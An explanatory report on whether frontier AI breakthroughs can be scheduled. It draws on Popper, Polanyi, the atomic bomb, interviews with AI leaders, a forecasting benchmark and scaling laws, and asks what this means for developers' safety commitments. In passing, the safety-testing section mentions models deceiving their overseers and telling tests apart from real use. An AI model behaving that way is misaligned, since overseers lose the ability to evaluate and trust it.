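# Whether frontier AI research can be scheduled, and what follows for safety commitments

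## What it means to say that AI progress cannot be scheduled

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. General-purpose models handle many kinds of task, from summarising documents to writing code. Much of the work of building one, such as buying chips, hiring engineers and reserving space in data centres, resembles the work of any other large industrial project. The rest is research, and researchers generally say that they cannot promise a discovery by a given date.

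Leaders of these companies also say they cannot be sure when advances will come. At Davos in January 2026, a moderator reminded Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, of his forecast that a model would match Nobel laureates across many fields by 2026 or 2027. Amodei replied that it is "always hard to know exactly when something will happen", though he did not expect to be far off, according to a transcript by Versolexis (2026). OpenAI has nonetheless publicly set targets of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

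Outsiders are unsure what they can hold such a company to. This uncertainty matters most for safety. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) repeats the company's 2028 target and adds that the company cannot assume that progress in safety and alignment (making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend) will keep pace with capabilities. A developer can keep some of its safety commitments only if researchers find methods that do not yet exist. If nobody can schedule research, such commitments may be worth little, or they may need a different form.

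### How a frontier model comes about

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts bit by bit until the model does well on its examples. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a general-purpose system into collecting data, pretraining, post-training, building the model into a product, releasing it, and monitoring it afterward. Before any of these stages, somebody has to think of an improvement and test it.

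Ideas are the hardest part of AI research to plan. A researcher may suspect that a different data mix, network layout or way of rewarding good answers will give a better model. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates the typical tasks of research scientists from those of research engineers. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and choose which ideas to pursue. Engineers write the code, watch runs for crashes, fix bugs and assemble datasets. A manager can schedule the engineers' tasks and expect ordinary delays. She can supply people and computers for the scientists' tasks, but she has no list of steps that leads to a good idea. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster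 Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that investing in research amounts to telling people to "come up with something".

Researchers test an idea on a small scale because a full-sized trial would cost too much. Sutskever's example was the transformer, the network design behind most current models. No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced it used more than 64 of that year's graphics chips. Patel objected that the field adopted the design only after people had validated it with more and more computing power, and Sutskever agreed. A developer can therefore decide when to run a small experiment, but not what it will show or whether the effect will hold in a model many times larger.

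Pretraining is the first and most compute-intensive stage of building the model itself, in which it learns to predict large amounts of data. Bengio and colleagues write that it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This stage most resembles planned engineering, because developers can estimate before a run roughly how much a bigger run will reduce the model's prediction error. They do this with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate the error to the model's size, data and computing power. Sutskever called scaling up pretraining a "very low-risk way of investing your resources". However, prediction error is an average over a very large amount of text, and a developer who knows it in advance still does not know whether the finished model will be able to find a flaw in a bank's software, for example.

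In post-training, developers refine the pretrained model by training it further on chosen examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. This work mixes planning and discovery. Running a known recipe is engineering, but Bengio and colleagues describe developers alternating between training techniques and tests until the model meets the specification, and nobody fixes the number of rounds beforehand. They also report that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing power when they are used. Patel remarked that he knew of no relationship for newer recipes as clean as the one for pretraining. If both are right, part of the progress has moved from pretraining, the stage developers can plan best, to a stage where they have less basis for planning.

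While a model is being developed, safety testers check whether it has dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, and whether it behaves as intended. The developer can book the testers for a certain week, but it can't know in advance what they will find or how long a fix will take. Building a filter against harmful requests is routine, but stopping a model from deceiving its overseers may require a method that nobody has. Bengio and colleagues note that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so testers also need to invent some new methods.

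The developer decides whether to release a model, to whom and with what restrictions. It can also use the model internally first, which Toner and colleagues say is common, so the capability may exist well before the release date.

The work is less orderly than this sequence suggests. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in frontier research. It considers sorting them by stage of training but rejects this because some tasks, such as writing experiment code, recur at several stages and others fit none. It sorts them by activity instead: decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate. Deciding and designing happen during both pretraining and post-training, so there is no clear border between discovery and engineering. OpenAI adds that a failure in any part of the process can hold up the whole loop.

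Companies routinely fix a model's release date and let its content vary, putting into the September model whatever improvements are ready by August. The dispute about scheduling is over the other case, where a developer fixes the content, such as a model that does a researcher's job, and the date depends on the slowest and least certain step.

### Forecasts, schedules and commitments

A forecast states how likely something is to happen by a given time, and it commits nobody to making it happen. Someone who gives a 30 per cent chance of an automated researcher by 2028 may turn out to be badly calibrated, but she breaks no promise if there isn't one by then. A schedule is a plan that assigns dates to results and that people are expected to meet, so somebody has to explain why a result is late. The same date can be read as either. OpenAI called its research targets goals, while a writer at The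 Information described them as a "very specific prediction". Committing staff and chips to a goal makes it more like a schedule, but Altman's warning of total failure makes OpenAI's targets more like a forecast.

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance, whether or not anyone can predict when they will arrive. For example, a government could cap the size of training runs, or a company could hold back a model until it has better safeguards.

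A developer makes a dated commitment when it promises to achieve or do something by a given date, and a conditional commitment when it promises to act if a stated condition is met, whenever that happens. OpenAI, for example, makes a conditional commitment to respond to an unacceptable safety risk with measures that include slowing or stopping development. Conditional commitments also make up much of developers' safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These published policies define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or stop. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

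The form of a promise does not settle whether the developer can keep it. That depends also on what it has promised, as these invented examples show:

| | Something the developer already knows how to do | Something that needs a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| **Dated** | Publish a risk report by 1 June | Have a reliable test for deception by 1 June |
| **Conditional** | Stop training if a model crosses a threshold | If a model crosses a threshold, apply a safeguard that nobody has yet invented |

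In this report, a breakthrough is a discovery that further progress needs and that nobody yet knows how to make. The unpredictability of research matters in the right-hand column. Even there the two rows differ, because a developer that lacks the safeguard can still stop, provided that its policy requires it to.

### Four claims in one slogan

People who say that AI progress cannot be scheduled may mean any of four things, and they often slide from one to another.

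The date claim is that nobody can know in advance when a given breakthrough will come. It concerns single events.

The rate claim is that nobody can forecast how fast the field as a whole will advance. It does not follow from the date claim, because the total of many events can be predictable even when each event is not. An insurer cannot predict which houses will burn down next year, but it can estimate the number of fires well enough to set a premium. Whether AI research is predictable in the same way is an empirical question. If progress depends on a few large discoveries, the variation would average out much less than it does for fires across a million houses.

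The control claim is that nobody can deliberately slow or steer progress. Where the date and rate claims concern knowledge, this one concerns power.

The promise claim is that nobody can hold a developer to its promises about progress. This is a judgement about responsibility, so facts about research cannot establish it on their own. It also requires a premise about when people are answerable for their promises.

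A drug trial shows why the date claim does not entail the control claim. A company gives a new drug to several hundred patients because it does not know whether the drug works, and a monitoring board can halt the trial if too many of them fall seriously ill. The board can do this without knowing how the trial would have ended, as long as it has a count of serious illnesses so far, a limit agreed beforehand and authority over the next dose. If anyone knew the result in advance, there would be little reason to hold the trial or have a board. An AI developer can likewise stop a training run partway through without knowing what the model would have learned.

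The comparison has limits. One sponsor controls every dose in a trial, whereas several companies in more than one country train frontier models, and one company stopping does not stop its rivals. A monitoring board counts patients who are already ill, while an AI developer would want to stop before any harm occurs and so needs tests that detect danger early. These problems of coordination and measurement are serious obstacles to pacing, but knowing the date of the next breakthrough would not solve either of them.

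An event can also be predictable without being controllable. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot delay it. Steering AI progress is also harder than slowing it. A developer can slow progress by withholding chips and staff, but moving them towards a particular goal, such as better alignment methods, does not guarantee a discovery.

### The argument about safety commitments

Together, the four claims form an argument that developers are not answerable for their safety commitments. Few people would defend the whole argument in this form, but writing it out shows how much the conclusion depends on each step.

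1. Further progress at the frontier, in capabilities and in safety research alike, depends on breakthroughs.
2. Nobody can know in advance when a given breakthrough will come.
3. If nobody can know when the breakthroughs will come, nobody can forecast the rate of progress.
4. If nobody can forecast the rate of progress, nobody can control it, whether by slowing research or by steering it.
5. Whether a developer can keep its safety commitments depends on the rate of progress, in capabilities or in safety research.
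6. Nobody can fairly hold a developer to a promise whose fulfilment depends on something that the developer can neither forecast nor control.

Conclusion: nobody can fairly hold frontier developers to their safety commitments.

The conclusion follows if all six premises are true. Premise 1 would fail if developers could make much progress by enlarging and refining what they already have. Premise 3 moves from single discoveries to the whole field, and premise 4 moves from what developers can know to what they can do. The insurer and the drug trial are counterexamples to the general principles behind these steps, but AI may still be a special case. Premise 5 is too broad as it stands, since a developer can publish a risk report on time however its research is going. Premise 6 is a moral claim that conflicts with ordinary commercial practice. A builder who agrees to a fixed completion date cannot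 forecast or control the weather, but the client may still claim damages if bad weather delays the work, because the builder accepted that risk in the contract.

A more modest argument keeps premise 2, narrows premise 6 to promises to make a discovery by a certain date, and concludes only that nobody can fairly hold a developer to such a promise. This argument is much easier to defend, although the builder's case still counts against it. It does not excuse a developer that promised to stop at a capability threshold and then continued past it.

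### Three positions

Some people argue that frontier AI progress cannot be scheduled because it depends on breakthroughs, and that anyone who promises a breakthrough by a certain date misunderstands research. The Good Science Project, writing about science funding in general, calls this misunderstanding the "train schedule" model of progress.

People who think progress is predictable in aggregate accept that nobody can predict when a particular breakthrough will happen, but they reject premise 3. Their usual method, as Epoch AI describes it, is to draw a line through past measurements and extend it.

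Those who think progress can be paced without being predicted reject premise 4. They argue that whoever controls the chips, training runs and releases can limit them at any time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until developers share safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*.

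One person can hold more than one of these views. Someone may think every target date for a breakthrough is a guess and still want a legal cap on training runs. A forecaster may trust the trend lines but doubt that rival companies would ever slow down together. However, a developer would be inconsistent if it used those trend lines to raise money and later excused a broken safety commitment by saying that nobody could have forecast the rate of progress.

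## The case that research breakthroughs cannot be scheduled

The date claim is that nobody can know in advance when a given breakthrough will come. The main reason to accept it is that a schedule for a discovery would have to include steps that nobody knows yet, whereas builders can schedule a bridge because they know the steps and how long each one takes. This argument is much older than the current dispute about AI. The philosopher Karl Popper used a version of it against people who thought they could foretell history, and Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, used another against people who wanted governments to direct science.

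### Popper on tomorrow's knowledge

Popper's target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was the belief that social scientists can find laws of history and use them to predict its course. He called this belief historicism. According to the essay *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he thought his earlier work had shown only that historicism was a poor method, and he claimed in the book's preface to have now refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". The refutation has five steps:

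1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no historical science that predicts history in the way that theoretical physics predicts physical events.
5. Historicists therefore have a mistaken aim, and historicism collapses.

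A writer for Mises Wire, a publication of the Mises Institute, calls step 2 the key step. The argument for it is that people cannot know today what they will only find out tomorrow. A physicist who predicted the theory of relativity in full in 1890 would have had to state the theory, and would therefore have discovered it then. Likewise, anyone who could describe exactly the next great improvement on the transformer could start building it today.

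This is close to a truth of logic, but it concerns the content of a discovery and does not rule out estimating how often discoveries come. An insurer can likewise estimate the number of fires without knowing which houses will burn. Popper also granted that scientific theories can exclude some outcomes, even though they cannot narrow the possibilities down to one, and a forecaster who assigns probabilities to a range of dates claims no more than this.

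Popper's argument is a problem for a developer that wants to turn a research target into a schedule. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher specifies what the system will do but not how it will work. A developer can attach a date to such a target, but if reaching it requires discoveries, the developer cannot calculate the date by adding up the time each step will take, as it could for a bridge. The date has to be based on something else, such as past trends or a guess.

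Popper also argued against relying on trends. History happens only once, and he denied that anyone can find a law by observing a single process. A naturalist who had only ever seen one caterpillar would have no reason to expect a butterfly. Someone who extrapolates from past AI progress likewise assumes that no comparable change lies ahead. Still, the naturalist could have predicted the caterpillar's length from one day to the next quite well for weeks, and would have been wrong only at the change that mattered most. Popper's argument cannot settle whether AI progress contains any such changes.

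### Polanyi's jigsaw

Polanyi was more interested in how scientists organise their work. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, describes a 1935 conversation with Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Soviet theorist, as decisive for him. Bukharin told him that science exists to serve economic needs and that pure science was a futile idea. In Britain, too, a large meeting of scientists resolved in 1943 that research would no longer be an end in itself.

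Polanyi (1962) replied in *The Republic of Science* by comparing research to an enormous jigsaw puzzle that someone hires helpers to finish quickly. If she divides the pieces among them and has them work separately, hardly any pieces will fit together. If she gives each helper a full copy of the puzzle, the team will do little better than its best member. They do far better working together on one puzzle in sight of each other, because each piece that one helper places shows the others what to try next. If a supervisor told every helper which piece to place, the team could make only the moves she could see herself.

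Polanyi thought scientists work like helpers on a shared puzzle, except that they respond to one another's published results. Nobody knows what the finished picture looks like, so they can only advance one step at a time, and the person closest to each step is the best judge of it. He concluded, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." He called practical benefits "doubly unpredictable" because they depend on unpredictable discoveries and are incidental to what the discoverers were seeking.

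Polanyi's example was the atomic bomb. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC programme where someone asked them what technical uses the theory of relativity might have. Einstein had published it forty years before, and neither man could think of any. A few months later the United States exploded the first atomic bomb. Polanyi argued that Einstein could not have foreseen this when he began, because scientists had to make a dozen or more other major discoveries first.

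The example is good evidence that Einstein could not have foreseen the uses of his theory, but weaker evidence that nobody could foresee them in 1945. By then the American government had been running a secret project to build the bomb for more than two years, and people inside it could have answered the BBC's question at once. Polanyi and Russell failed partly because they lacked information that others had. The project also shows that a central authority can set scientists a practical goal and reach it once the main discoveries have been made.

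Polanyi's second case dates from 1945, when the committee that distributed government money to British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. The Society circulated its recommendations a year later, and they had hardly any effect. Polanyi took this to show that no central authority can improve on scientists' own choices, but one failed attempt is weak evidence for such a general claim.

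He also explicitly excluded the work of industrial and government laboratories, and frontier developers run industrial laboratories. His argument therefore applies to them only where their researchers, like the jigsaw helpers, must find a next step that no manager can assign. Like Popper's argument, it leaves the rate of progress open. An observer could count how many pieces the helpers place in an hour, but would still need to know the size of the puzzle to estimate when they will finish.

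Polanyi agreed with only half of the claim that nobody can slow or steer progress. He thought a government could stop research, and he cited the Soviet Union, which stopped genetics research for twenty-five years. But he denied that a government could produce a particular advance on demand.

Frontier researchers also differ from the helpers in Polanyi's puzzle because they often hide their work from one another. Sutskever declined to tell Patel his ideas about how models could learn more like people do, because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". By Polanyi's reasoning, such secrecy should slow the field. It also leaves outsiders less able to predict what is about to happen, as Polanyi and Russell were in 1945.

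### Szilard and the missing element

People can know that a technology is coming without knowing when, as the years before the atomic bomb show. In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If an atom struck by one neutron gave off two, those two could strike other atoms, and the release of energy would multiply. Szilard knew he needed an element that behaved this way, but he did not know which one did.

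The answer came five years later from people who were not looking for it. In Berlin in December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were studying the effects of bombarding uranium with neutrons when they found barium, a much lighter element. Physicists soon worked out that the uranium nucleus had split, and in 1939 several groups showed that the split released extra neutrons.

In 1939 Leo Szilard, the first person to foresee nuclear chain reactions, drafted a letter to warn the American government about nuclear weapons. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that even he could not have said that the first weapon would be ready for testing in six years.

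However, until fission was discovered in December 1938, Szilard needed a discovery that nobody could have scheduled. Afterwards, more and more of the work was engineering that people could plan, such as separating uranium-235 and building reactors. So the years before the discovery support the claim that breakthroughs cannot be dated, and the years after support it less and less. People who disagree about AI schedules often disagree about whether AI still needs such a discovery or has reached the engineering stage.

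AI researchers have one advantage over Szilard in 1933. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible. Once people know that something is possible, he said, it is "a question of when and not if". But researchers can know that general intelligence is possible without knowing when they will build it.

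### Is AI still waiting for a discovery?

In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that he believes the field is returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He described 2012 to 2020 as an earlier age of research, when people tried many things to see what would happen. From about 2020 to 2025 came an age of scaling, when developers could put more data and computing power into pretraining and expect a better model. Pretraining data will run out, and he doubts that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

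Sutskever thinks today's models lack reliable generalisation, the ability to apply what they have learned to new situations. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well, and most people would expect this second student to have the better career. He expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and he said that nobody knows how to build the kind of system he has in mind.

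Sutskever qualified this a few days later. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports him saying that scaling will continue to bring improvements and that progress will not stall, but that "something important" will still be missing. This claim is narrower and easier to defend. If scaling keeps working, developers can plan for a good deal of progress, though not for the missing part. The claim is also harder to test, since several more years of steady improvement would be consistent with it.

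Sutskever has a commercial interest in this question because his company is betting on new ideas. His emphasis may also have changed. An earlier interview with Patel, from his time at OpenAI, has a chapter headed "New ideas are overrated", though the heading may not capture what he argued. He estimates that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away, which is the kind of range one would expect from someone who thinks a discovery is missing.

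At DeepMind, by contrast, language, concepts and abstractions turned out to be "a lot easier than we were all expecting", Hassabis told the journalist Cleo Abram. He and his colleagues had thought they might need one, two or three more breakthroughs, but transformers with some reinforcement learning on top were enough. In a talk at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis called the success of transformers with language probably his only scientific surprise in fifteen years. He had not expected a system to be able to learn language from the internet alone, without acting in the real world or a simulation.

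If he remembers correctly, DeepMind's researchers overestimated how many discoveries they needed, which is a more serious mistake than misjudging how long one of them would take. He was recalling an old expectation, not a written forecast, so the exact number deserves little weight. But he was wrong about a question he had every reason to think hard about.

Hassabis also told a story in his talk about how little warning a breakthrough can give. In DeepMind's early days, its researchers tried to train a program to play the video game Pong using only the pixels on the screen. For months (he remembers six, but says it may have been two), the program lost every game 21–0. The company was running out of money, and he wondered whether they had started ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, then many points, then whole games. Until that first point, he could not tell from the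 scores whether success was a week or a decade away.

Hassabis does not think the surprises are over. In a conversation CMSWire published, an interviewer told him that models still cannot learn continually, because using a model does not change what it learned in training. He replied that DeepMind's game-playing programs could build on what they already knew, but that it "remains to be seen" whether those techniques will work in the messier real world. He also told Abram that nobody has fully worked out how to combine today's large models with the kind of search that DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, used to plan its moves.

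With Sutskever's reliable generalisation, there are three candidates for the next idea as important as the transformer. The list may be too long, because one discovery might solve all three problems or scaling might make them disappear as it did with language, or too short, because solving them might reveal others. Hassabis nonetheless said in the Stanford talk that he expected artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, in about 2030, give or take a year. That range is narrow, given that he remembers miscounting the breakthroughs that language required.

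### What a few missing discoveries do to a date

A small calculation can show roughly how wide the range should be. Suppose a goal requires three discoveries, each takes two years on average, and researchers cannot start on one until they have made the previous one. Suppose also that they are as likely to succeed in one month as in any other, however long they have been trying. This kind of waiting time is called exponential.

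The average total is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 years. To find the spread, note that researchers have not reached the goal after *t* years if they have made no discoveries, one discovery or two. Adding up the probabilities of those three cases gives

P(still waiting after *t* years) = e^(−*t*/2) × [1 + *t*/2 + (*t*/2)²/2].

There is a one in ten chance that the goal arrives in under about 2.2 years and a one in ten chance that it takes more than about 10.6, even though the forecaster knows exactly how many discoveries the goal requires and how long each takes on average.

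In practice she would not know the number. The last row of the table shows the result if it is equally likely to be any number from one to five and each discovery still takes two years on average.

| Discoveries needed | Average total (years) | One chance in ten of less than | One chance in ten of more than | Chance of arrival within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0.2 years | 4.6 years | 63% |
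| Three | 6 | 2.2 years | 10.6 years | 8% |
| Five | 10 | 4.9 years | 16.0 years | 0.4% |
| One to five, equally likely | 6 | 1.0 years | 12.1 years | 20% |

The average time to arrival is six years whether the forecaster knows that three breakthroughs are needed or thinks the number is somewhere between one and five. But her uncertainty about the number raises the chance of arrival within two years from 8 to 20 per cent, and it lengthens the worst delays. If she were also unsure of the average waiting time for each breakthrough, the range would be even wider.

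A manager cannot narrow the range by waiting, either. Under these assumptions, a team that has searched for two years without success still faces an average wait of two more years. Its failures so far don't indicate that the discovery is near, much as Hassabis could not tell from a run of defeats at Pong that a win was close.

Unpredictable research can succeed early just as it can succeed late, although people often cite the unpredictability as a reason to expect delay. If exactly three discoveries are needed, there is a 58 per cent chance of reaching the goal before the six-year average, because a few very long delays pull the average up. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* gives the example of powered flight. In 1903 the New York Times suggested that a flying machine might take one million to ten million years to develop, and the Wright brothers flew about two months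 later. A developer that cannot rule out a breakthrough next year therefore has a reason to prepare its safeguards now.

The calculation's assumptions favour a wide range. If researchers learn from failed attempts and get steadily closer, the time each discovery takes varies less and the range is narrower. If separate teams can work on all three discoveries at once, the average total time falls to about 3.7 years, with one chance in ten of less than 1.2 years and one in ten of more than 6.7. The number of discoveries matters most. If the same six years of progress consisted of thirty small discoveries, each taking a fifth of a year on average, the corresponding range would be only about 4.6 to 7.4 years. So the case against scheduling is strong if progress depends on a few large discoveries, and much weaker if it depends on many small ones.

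### Asking models to predict science

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested whether AI models can forecast scientific advances. Developers train a model on text up to a cutoff date, so researchers can ask it to predict later discoveries. The team collected 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026, taking those in the natural sciences from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and those in AI from lists of prominent papers and from benchmark leaderboards. They turned these advances into a set of 17,429 questions called CUSP, which they put to six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

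There were four kinds of questions: whether an advance would happen by a certain date, which of four methods would make it possible, how the model itself would solve the problem, and in what month the result would appear. One set concerned a December 2025 finding that certain compounds strengthened pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening fentanyl's effects on the heart and breathing. GPT-5.4 answered that nobody would show this by December 2025, chose the wrong method, and predicted that the result would appear in November 2029.

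The models did best at picking the method. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79.2 per cent of the time, and the weakest model, LLaMA 3.3, did so 43.4 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent. But the questions were multiple choice, so the discovery was already among the options and a model only had to recognise it. When the models had to propose an approach themselves, GPT-5.4 scored 5.04 out of 10 overall and 3.3 for how closely its proposals matched what had worked. This is roughly what one would expect from Popper's argument, since recognising a good idea is much easier than having it first.

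The six models scored between 45.3 and 52.6 per cent at predicting whether an advance would happen at all, about as well as tossing a coin. Answering "no" every time would have scored 57.03 per cent. This is only a rough comparison, because Wu and colleagues corrected the models' scores for any tendency to favour one answer, and always answering "no" is the extreme case of that tendency.

A more serious problem is that GPT-5.4 scored about 50 per cent on advances from before its cutoff, some of which it may have read about in training, and 49 per cent on later ones. If a model does no better than chance on events from before its cutoff, its failure on later events may come from how the questions are built as much as from an inability to predict.

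Every model tended to predict dates that were too late. The median error ran from four months for LLaMA 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o, and GPT-5.4 came within three months of the right date only 15 per cent of the time. Part of this lateness comes from the test. Wu and colleagues could only ask about advances that had happened by March 2026, so a sensible forecaster who gave some weight to later years would guess too late on average. Always guessing the average publication date would have beaten every model, but this means little because no forecaster could have known that average beforehand.

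A question about OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark for AI agents, avoids this problem because the outcome was still unknown. Wu and colleagues told the models that the best score in April 2026 was 79.6 per cent and asked when someone would reach 83 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in May, earlier than every model had predicted. This is another case of progress arriving early, though it is only one question.

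The experiment also cannot show that nobody could have forecast these advances, because the models may simply be poor forecasters. Wu and colleagues checked this by giving people the same background material they gave GPT-4o for 100 advances in AI. The people were right 73 per cent of the time about whether an advance would happen, against 52.5 per cent for GPT-4o, and they also did better on method and timing. Some may have half-remembered the results, although they were told to skip any they recognised, and GPT-4o was one of the older models in the study. Even so, the people did much better than chance with the same evidence, which suggests that at least some advances can be predicted.

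More information from before the model's cutoff also helped, but not by much. When Wu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 search the web for such material, its timing score rose by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unrestricted search, which let it find the published result itself, raised the score by a further 0.44. The model therefore mostly lacked information from after the cutoff, as a defender of the date claim would expect. A better forecaster, however, might have drawn more from the earlier material.

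All of these questions concern single advances, and Wu and colleagues say their results may not extend to the development of whole fields. The models were also considerably better at dating advances in AI (average timing score 0.481) than in biology (0.272) or chemistry (0.198). One possible reason is that the AI questions include benchmark records, which researchers often break in small, fairly regular steps.

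## The case that frontier progress is predictable in aggregate

Frontier progress may be predictable in aggregate because a developer's researchers make many small improvements in a year, such as cleaner data, a more stable training recipe or faster code for the chips. Some arrive late and others early, so the surprises partly cancel out.

### Why a total can be steadier than its parts

Suppose that improvements are about equally large and arrive independently, at random times. The number that arrive in a year then follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is the square root of the average. If an average year has 100 improvements, the standard deviation is 10, or 10 per cent of the average, and only about one year in fifty has fewer than 80. If an average year has one improvement, the standard deviation is 1, or 100 per cent of the average.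 More than a third of years then have none, and about a quarter have two or more.

Popper could be right about every one of the hundred, and a manager could still plan on roughly 90 to 110 of them.

The calculation fails if the improvements differ greatly in size. Suppose an average year brings 99 improvements worth one unit each and one worth 99 units. The count is still 100, but half of the year's progress now depends on one discovery, and the total varies by about 50 per cent instead of 10.

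It also fails if the improvements share a bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips, which delays every experiment at once. If the chip supply moves the whole year's output up or down by 30 per cent, having more separate improvements will not reduce that variation.

Finally, a forecaster who relies on the average rate of past progress will be misled once researchers have used up the gains from the methods that produced it. An insurer with decades of records on brick houses would have the same trouble if the town began to build in wood.

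People who say that breakthroughs cannot be scheduled disagree with this case largely over how many discoveries progress needs and how large they are. If Sutskever is right that one missing idea matters more than a long list of refinements, forecasts of overall progress should be nearly as bad as forecasts of that idea.

### What a scaling law predicts

The best evidence for the aggregate view comes from pretraining. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a single formula to the results:

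*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*L* is the loss, or prediction error, averaged over a large amount of text. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next.

*E* is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data. It is above zero because even a perfect model could not always predict the next word. *N* is the number of weights in the model, and *A*/*N*^*a* is the extra loss from the model's limited size. *D* is the number of training tokens, and *B*/*D*^*b* is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents *a* and *b* determine how quickly each kind of extra loss shrinks as *N* and *D* grow.

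*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the values fitted to more than 400 models: *A* is about 406.4, *B* about 410.7, *a* about 0.34 and *b* about 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues put *E* at about 1.69. Their own large model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table shows the formula's results for Chinchilla and for a model with ten times the weights and ten times the data.

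| | Floor (*E*) | Extra loss from size | Extra loss from data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times the weights and data | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

A training run takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so the larger model needs about a hundred times as much computation as Chinchilla. This increase halves the avoidable loss (the part above the floor), and halving it again would take roughly another hundredfold increase. Chinchilla has a perplexity of 6.9, meaning that its predictions of the next token are about as uncertain as a choice among 6.9 equally likely options. Perplexity falls to 6.1 for the larger model and can't fall below 5.4.

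Developers mainly use such formulas to divide a budget between model size and training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the rule that if *a* and *b* are nearly equal, a developer should increase size and data in about the same proportion. For Chinchilla, this meant about 20 tokens per weight.

Scaling laws have misled people, however. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, researchers in 2020 extrapolated from the early part of many training runs instead of waiting for them to finish. Their law favoured models too large for their data, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that most large models of the time had this fault. The newer formula from Hoffmann and colleagues is not exact either. It put the best size for Chinchilla's compute budget at 40 billion weights, but they built a model of 70 billion because their other methods gave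 a larger size.

The formula also predicts poorly for runs much larger than those used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to smaller runs and found that its errors in predicting larger ones grew with the gap in computing power. Its general shape has held up better. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same formula to models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. The exponents were similar, but the best mix of model size and data used 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as under Chinchilla's rule. A developer can therefore expect a smooth curve, but must measure it for its own training recipe.

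According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from a series of small models trained with the same method, each using at most about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It fitted a curve to their losses, with a floor like Hoffmann and colleagues' *E*, and extended it to the size of the full run. OpenAI says it made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results. The final loss, measured on a body of the company's own code, was very close to the prediction.

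This is a strong result, since the extrapolation covered a factor of 10,000, but it is one success that a company chose to publish about itself. Outsiders may soon have more evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI published how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time and called on other developers to do the same (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026).

### Lower loss is not a known ability

However, people don't buy or fear a model because of its loss. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that loss can be an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks, which is why Hoffmann and colleagues also tested Chinchilla on such tasks directly.

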